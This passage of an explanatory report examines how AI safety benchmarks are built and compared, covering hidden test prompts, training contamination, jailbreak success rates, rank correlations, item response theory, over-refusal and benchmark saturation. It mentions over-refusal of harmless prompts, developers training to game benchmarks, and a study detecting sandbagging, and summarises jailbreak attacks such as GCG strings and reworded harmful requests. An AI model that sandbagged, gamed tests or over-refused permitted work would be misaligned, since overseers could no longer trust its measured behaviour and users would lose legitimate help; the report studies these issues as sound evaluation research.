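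Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google's own account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that promises not to log prompts, backed by contracts, had long kept outside tests confidential. Trask and colleagues, many of whom also work at Google, warn that prompts could still leak into later training by accident.

Outsiders have little means of checking whether a model was trained on test prompts. In a transparency report hosted by Stanford University, Google scored zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. Google describes its fine-tuning data only in general terms, such as instructions paired with responses and records of human preferences. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the data included a particular test prompt or another prompt from the same source.

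When developers replace one of their own private tests, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, a lower score on the new test could mean that its prompts are harder or less familiar, or that the new model is less safe. Running both tests on the same model would rule out the last explanation, but separating difficulty from familiarity would still require a comparison like the one AILuminate's two sets allow.

### Private tests without a public counterpart

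The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations, including versions of Fortress and OR-Bench, with its own AA-Safety-Adversarial. That evaluation tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used. The overall score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of helpful answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight.

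A model that does well on the four public evaluations and badly on AA-Safety-Adversarial has not necessarily overfitted, because the evaluations differ in their topics and in how they disguise requests. Only unpublished prompts could help to detect training on the public sets, and a test developed in-house is not necessarily secret.

For its index, the firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally without separate safety classifiers. A difference in results between the two groups could therefore come from the classifiers.

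Artificial Analysis (2026) has another index, which ranks models built for making decisions. In November, it raised the share of private data in that index from 25% to 45%, partly to guard against gaming. It also dropped WildGuardTest, one of the two Ai2 tests used for Tülu 3, because most models now do very well on it.

The security company Gray Swan keeps all its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks get help with chemical or biological weapons. The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds against each of three models the company tested in November 2026.

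| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Subtracting these rates from 100% does not give refusal rates comparable to those on AdvBench or HarmBench, because the prompts are jailbreaks, many of them based on attacks from public competitions, and they cover only two topics. The rates are also per attempt, while a real attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 25% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and a 69% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

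The low rates are still useful evidence, because no developer can have copied the answers from a public dataset. But without matching public items for comparison, they can't show whether the same models are overfitted to public tests.

### Hidden prompts written to a public specification

Even a perfectly secret test may overstate how well a model handles new requests. Let r_practice be a model's refusal rate on the practice prompts, r_official its rate on hidden prompts from the same pool, and r_new its rate on requests that other people wrote independently. Then

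r_practice − r_new = (r_practice − r_official) + (r_official − r_new)

A pair of public and hidden prompt sets like AILuminate's measures only the difference between a model's scores on those two sets. Suppose a model scores 99% on the public prompts, 97% on the hidden prompts and 80% on requests from elsewhere. Comparing the two sets shows the 2-point drop but misses the further 17-point drop on requests from elsewhere.

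In the earlier hotel example, a developer could publish half of the prompts about hotel mischief and hide the other half. A model trained on the published half might refuse every hidden prompt and still write the fake doctor's note for the gym. Testing on the hidden half would show that the model had done more than memorise the published prompts, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned to refuse other kinds of harmful requests.

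The same problem appeared in Tülu 3, where extra training data raised the score on IFEval but not on a test with other types of constraint. A hidden test using IFEval's constraint types would probably have shown most of that gain but not the lack of progress on other types.

AILuminate's public specification includes its hazard categories and its rules for what counts as an unsafe answer, so developers can write or generate as many training prompts as they like to fit it. MLCommons discourages techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and may ban a system for breaking its rules. But its guidelines describe the offline practice test as a tool for aligning systems to the benchmark, and it would be hard to say where acceptable practice ends.

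Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's prompts private but publishing its design. They argue that outsiders need to know what a benchmark measures before they can trust it, and that a company running a secret test could favour its paying clients. Those are good reasons to publish the design, even though doing so helps developers train for the test.

As a partial remedy, MLCommons could take the practice prompts from two of its three suppliers and the official prompts from the third. A gap between a model's scores on the two sets would then also reflect how much the model depends on particular writers' topics and phrasing. The suppliers' prompts might differ in difficulty, so MLCommons would need to compare the gap with the gap for models that had trained on none of the prompts.

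Test prompts can also come from real users instead of being written for a test. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the evaluation company Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations with AI. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models that could use software tools. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

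These requests reflect what some real users ask for, although Arena limited them to cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. They are less secret than AILuminate's reserve prompts because a user already sent each one to at least one AI model in the original conversation.

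## Why safety benchmarks rank models differently

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked models alike, but agreement among refusal benchmarks was often close to zero or negative. If two benchmarks both measured how reliably models refuse harmful requests, they would rank the same models in roughly the same order, even if one had harder requests. Training on prompts from one benchmark's source could cause such disagreement, but so could differences in the requests, the judge or the test settings.

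### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Models with equal scores share the average of the ranks they would have taken up.

Golchin and Wetter published results for ten models on both the original benchmark requests and versions they reworded to remove openly negative language. The table gives each model's attack success rate (ASR), with its rank in brackets, where 1 is the lowest ASR.

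| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | AdvBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% (1.5) | 0.5% (1.5) | 81.2% (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% (1.5) | 0.5% (1.5) | 95.7% (10) |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% (3.5) | 4.0% (3) | 87.0% (5) |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% (3.5) | 4.5% (4) | 85.0% (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% (5) | 5.0% (5) | 89.4% (6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% (6) | 11.0% (7) | 82.6% (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% (7) | 8.5% (6) | 79.7% (1) |
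| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% (8) | 21.5% (9) | 92.3% (9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% (9) | 14.0% (8) | 91.8% (8) |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% (10) | 36.0% (10) | 90.8% (7) |

No model moves more than one place between AdvBench and HarmBench. The squared rank differences add up to 4.5, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 27/990, or 0.97. Between the original and reworded versions of AdvBench, they add up to 132, so ρ = 1 − 792/990, or 0.20. This formula is slightly inexact when models tie, but the exact method gives the same two values.

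More than half of the 132 comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which goes from joint safest to least safe. Without it, the correlation would be 0.58. Rewording changed the order even more on HarmBench, where ρ is about −0.1, and somewhat less on StrongREJECT, where it is 0.42.

Ten models are a small sample. If they were a random selection of models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.20, and from about 0.87 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.97. The intervals don't overlap, so rewording probably did change the order, but the size of the change is unclear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. The rank correlation between two measures of agent safety was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18.

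The rankings also depend on very few answers. Seven of the ten models gave five or fewer harmful answers to the 207 original AdvBench requests, so one or two different answers would change their order. On the reworded requests, each rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points. This makes neighbouring models hard to tell apart, but the 16-point gap between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large to be due to chance.

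The 0.97 correlation between AdvBench and HarmBench scores is weaker evidence than it looks that both measure the same real tendency. HarmBench's standard behaviours are partly modelled on AdvBench, both sets contain blunt direct requests, and GPT-5.1 judged the answers to both. The scores would correlate closely even if the tests measured only how models react to openly criminal wording.

The order of the models after rewording also reflects more than noise. The correlation between the reworded versions of AdvBench and HarmBench is 0.50, or 0.92 without GPT-4o, which came second on one and last on the other. However, the same model rewrote both sets, so some of this agreement comes from the shared method.

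### What eight benchmarks have in common

Item response theory, a method from exam design, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight benchmarks and 192 models. They treated models as test-takers and prompts as questions, and counted whatever response a benchmark rewards as the right answer. The probability of a right answer is

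P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates more able models from less able ones. If a = 2, a model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. A model one unit more able passes 88% of the time, and one a unit less able passes 12%.

The researchers fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. Factor analysis estimates a small number of underlying scores that would reproduce the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

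| Benchmark | What earns credit | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
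| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Word list | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Word list | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure nearly the same thing, and their scores correlate at 0.89. Some of that correlation may come from shared material, since Golchin and Wetter count SORRY-Bench among the datasets derived from AdvBench and HarmBench. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

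A simple average of safety scores is hard to interpret. If an evaluator averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, a model that refuses everything can gain on the first two and lose only on the third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting each ability separately and explaining the weights behind any combined score.

AdvBench and HarmBench fall into different groups, which is odd given their correlation of 0.97 in Golchin and Wetter's results. This may be because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored only AdvBench and Health-ORSC with a word list, while Golchin and Wetter used one judge for every benchmark. The contextual harm factor could therefore partly reflect which phrases a model uses when it refuses. Scoring the same AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge would test this.

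The third factor is the least certain. When the researchers analysed all the prompts together instead of one benchmark at a time, a two-factor model scored best on one standard criterion. They regard only the existence of at least two factors as robust.

### Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

Another large study, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), seems to contradict the link between strictness and over-refusal. It tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. If models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, the correlation would be clearly negative.

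Some models rarely refuse harmless prompts and also rarely give unsafe answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the toxic ones. Airavata, a small Indian model, did badly on both, with rates of 40.7% and 11.7%. DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model almost never refused harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the toxic ones.

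The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation in the published OR-Bench results is about −0.4, although with so few models even that could be due to chance.

Errors in judging could also hide a relationship. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges. Their over-refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates at only 0.36. Measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero, by roughly

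observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If agreement between judges is a fair measure of reliability, measurement error multiplies the true correlation by √(0.99 × 0.36), or about 0.6. A true correlation of −0.7, similar to the one between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, would appear as about −0.4. The two studies may therefore disagree less than it appears from their reported correlations.

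### Harm types, attacks and judges

Benchmarks cover different mixes of harm, and a model may be strict about weapons but lenient about fraud. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares rankings within one type of harm at a time. If the categories are meaningful, a benchmark's fraud ranking should match other benchmarks' fraud rankings more closely than it matches its own rankings for other harms. Fraud and deception met this condition most clearly, with an average correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks, while agreement was much weaker for some other types of harm. A claim about one type of harm therefore needs a comparison within that type, even if two benchmarks agree overall.

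Attacks also change the rankings. Kaiyom and colleagues scored nine models on HarmBench requests, first sent directly and then with GCG attack strings added. The two rankings correlate at 0.77. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third to sixth, while the 8B version of Llama 3 rose from sixth to third. Both tests used HarmBench behaviours, so familiarity with those behaviours would not by itself explain why some models' scores fell more than others'.

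The same group had trouble finding a reliable judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave usable verdicts on only 73% of a weak model's HarmBench answers, mostly because it refused to grade harmful text. If a judge skips the most harmful answers, an unsafe model could look safer than it is.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that judging answers with a simple list of refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings in the study. Readers often can't see these scoring differences in published results. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that familiar metric names such as "attack success rate" covered several different calculations. Some benchmarks count every successful jailbreak, others count a strategy only once, and others grade how severe the answer is.

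### Test settings that reverse a ranking

Even when the benchmark and models are fixed, the evaluator has to choose how to word the instructions, how much randomness to allow, how many worked examples to include and how to extract an answer. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tried combinations of these settings on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5. They used five benchmarks, with 48 combinations for each of four and 12 for the fifth.

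For each pair of models, they counted the combinations in which one model scored higher (N₊) and those in which the other did (N₋). The flip rate is

min(N₊, N₋) / number of combinations

It is 0 if the same model never loses, and at most 0.5. For each benchmark, the table shows the least stable pair and how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Highest flip rate | Orders found |
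|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 44% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35% | 5 |
| XSTest | Over-refusal | 29% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could rank the three models in any order by choosing the settings. Even with only the more conventional settings, five of the six orders were possible.

Part of the instability came from mixing scores based on the model's written answers with scores based on the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of answers. The order on TruthfulQA never changed when the researchers used only the probability method. On XSTest, all six orders still appeared when they used only written answers.

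Li and colleagues compared three models of similar size, which are easier to reorder than a weak model and a strong one. They tested no closed or large models and no jailbreaks. They also ran Qwen 2.5 through three popular evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by about 22 points on TruthfulQA and 23 on BBQ because the packages scored different things under the same benchmark name.

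Format has a similar effect on larger models. Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and the measured safety rate changed by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. That difference includes the effect of scoring the two formats differently.

Chance also affects rankings when a model's answers vary from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful prompts, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls randomness). Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some runs and a harmful answer in others. Most evaluators run each prompt once, so the order of two closely matched models may depend on the run.

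The way a server groups requests for processing matters less. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports that changing the grouping altered a model's behaviour in only about 0.16% of cases after scoring errors were corrected.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when many models score close to the maximum. AIMS, a Stanford University lab that analyses benchmarks prompt by prompt, marks HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) as saturated. The lab's analysis covers 81 models and 400 direct requests, and uses a simpler form of item response theory in which every request has the same discrimination.

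AIMS's *SORRY-Bench* analysis covers 31 models and also marks that benchmark as saturated. Eight of the models got the same label on every prompt that human annotators had checked for that model. The method can't assign such a model a definite ability because no prompt shows where its limit lies. This happened with only one model on HarmBench.

How saturated a benchmark looks depends on the models tested. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 19 of 77 models scored above 95% on HarmBench, and 67 of the 77 did so on 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-team transcripts. None of the 82 models tested on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts in 314 narrow risk categories, scored that high.

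The formula for the information in a prompt explains why high scores are a problem for rankings:

information = a² × P(1 − P)

The information a prompt gives about a model's ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model passes it. This value is 0.25 for a prompt the model passes half the time and about 0.01 for one it passes 99% of the time, so the easier prompt gives roughly a twenty-fifth as much information. Adding more easy prompts therefore improves the ranking of strong models very slowly.

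Suppose one model refuses 99% of 400 requests and another refuses 98%, so the first fails on four and the second on eight. If they fail on different requests, their results differ on only 12 of the 400. If the two models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen about 39% of the time.

HarmBench still separates weak models from strong ones easily. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 17 randomly chosen requests were enough to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.92 with the full benchmark's. It is mainly the safest models that are hard to rank, and these are often the ones readers want to compare.

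Scores may saturate because models have become better at refusing all harmful requests, or because developers trained them on requests like those in the benchmark. The scores alone can't distinguish between these causes. AIMS's HarmBench results come from direct requests, whereas the original benchmark adds jailbreak attacks, so a saturated score in AIMS is not evidence that models resist jailbreaks.

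### Isolating the effect of the training source

A model may also rank higher on one benchmark because it trained on prompts from that benchmark's source. For example, Tülu 3 70B's average lead over Qwen 2.5 72B came from the two Ai2 tests. The ranking studies above can't isolate this effect because they compare finished models that differ in many other ways and whose training data is often undisclosed.

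To isolate the effect of the training source, researchers could train one copy of a model on each of two prompt sources, then test both copies on both sources with the same judge and settings. If each copy did better on its own source's test, the training source alone would have reversed the ranking. Repeating the experiment with several base models would show how general the effect is.

*SafeSwitch* (2025) comes close to this design. Its method monitors a model's internal state for signs of an unsafe answer and can switch to a "refusal head", a separately trained output layer. The researchers trained refusal heads for Qwen2.5 7B on SORRY-Bench, on another collection called TrustLLM, or on both. Lower scores in their results appear to mean safer answers.

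| Training data for the refusal head | SORRY-Bench | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal head | 72.6 | 28.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| TrustLLM | 52.1 | 25.7 |
| Both | 11.1 | 9.0 |

Each of the two single-source versions did better than the other on the test from its own training source. The version trained on SORRY-Bench led by 26.7 points on the SORRY-Bench test. The version trained on TrustLLM led by only 0.4 points on the TrustLLM test, which is too small to count as a real reversal. The average advantage of a familiar source is therefore about 13.5 points, nearly all of it from the SORRY-Bench test.

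Training on TrustLLM lowered the SORRY-Bench score by 20 points, so it clearly helped with requests from another source. Training on SORRY-Bench lowered the TrustLLM score by only 2 points, but training on TrustLLM itself lowered it only slightly more, so an unfamiliar source can't be the main reason for the small gain. The experiment changed only an added component, so it doesn't show how much the source would matter in a model's full safety training.

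Item response theory might help detect whether a finished model was trained on some of a benchmark's prompts. Such a model might pass difficult prompts it had seen while failing easier ones it had not. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that detects such unusual patterns to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. When they told models to be extra cautious on only some HarmBench prompts, the statistic flagged at least 80% of these runs, and it falsely flagged 10% of ordinary models. They did not try it on models trained on test prompts. It would probably miss a model trained on the whole benchmark, because that model would simply look more able.
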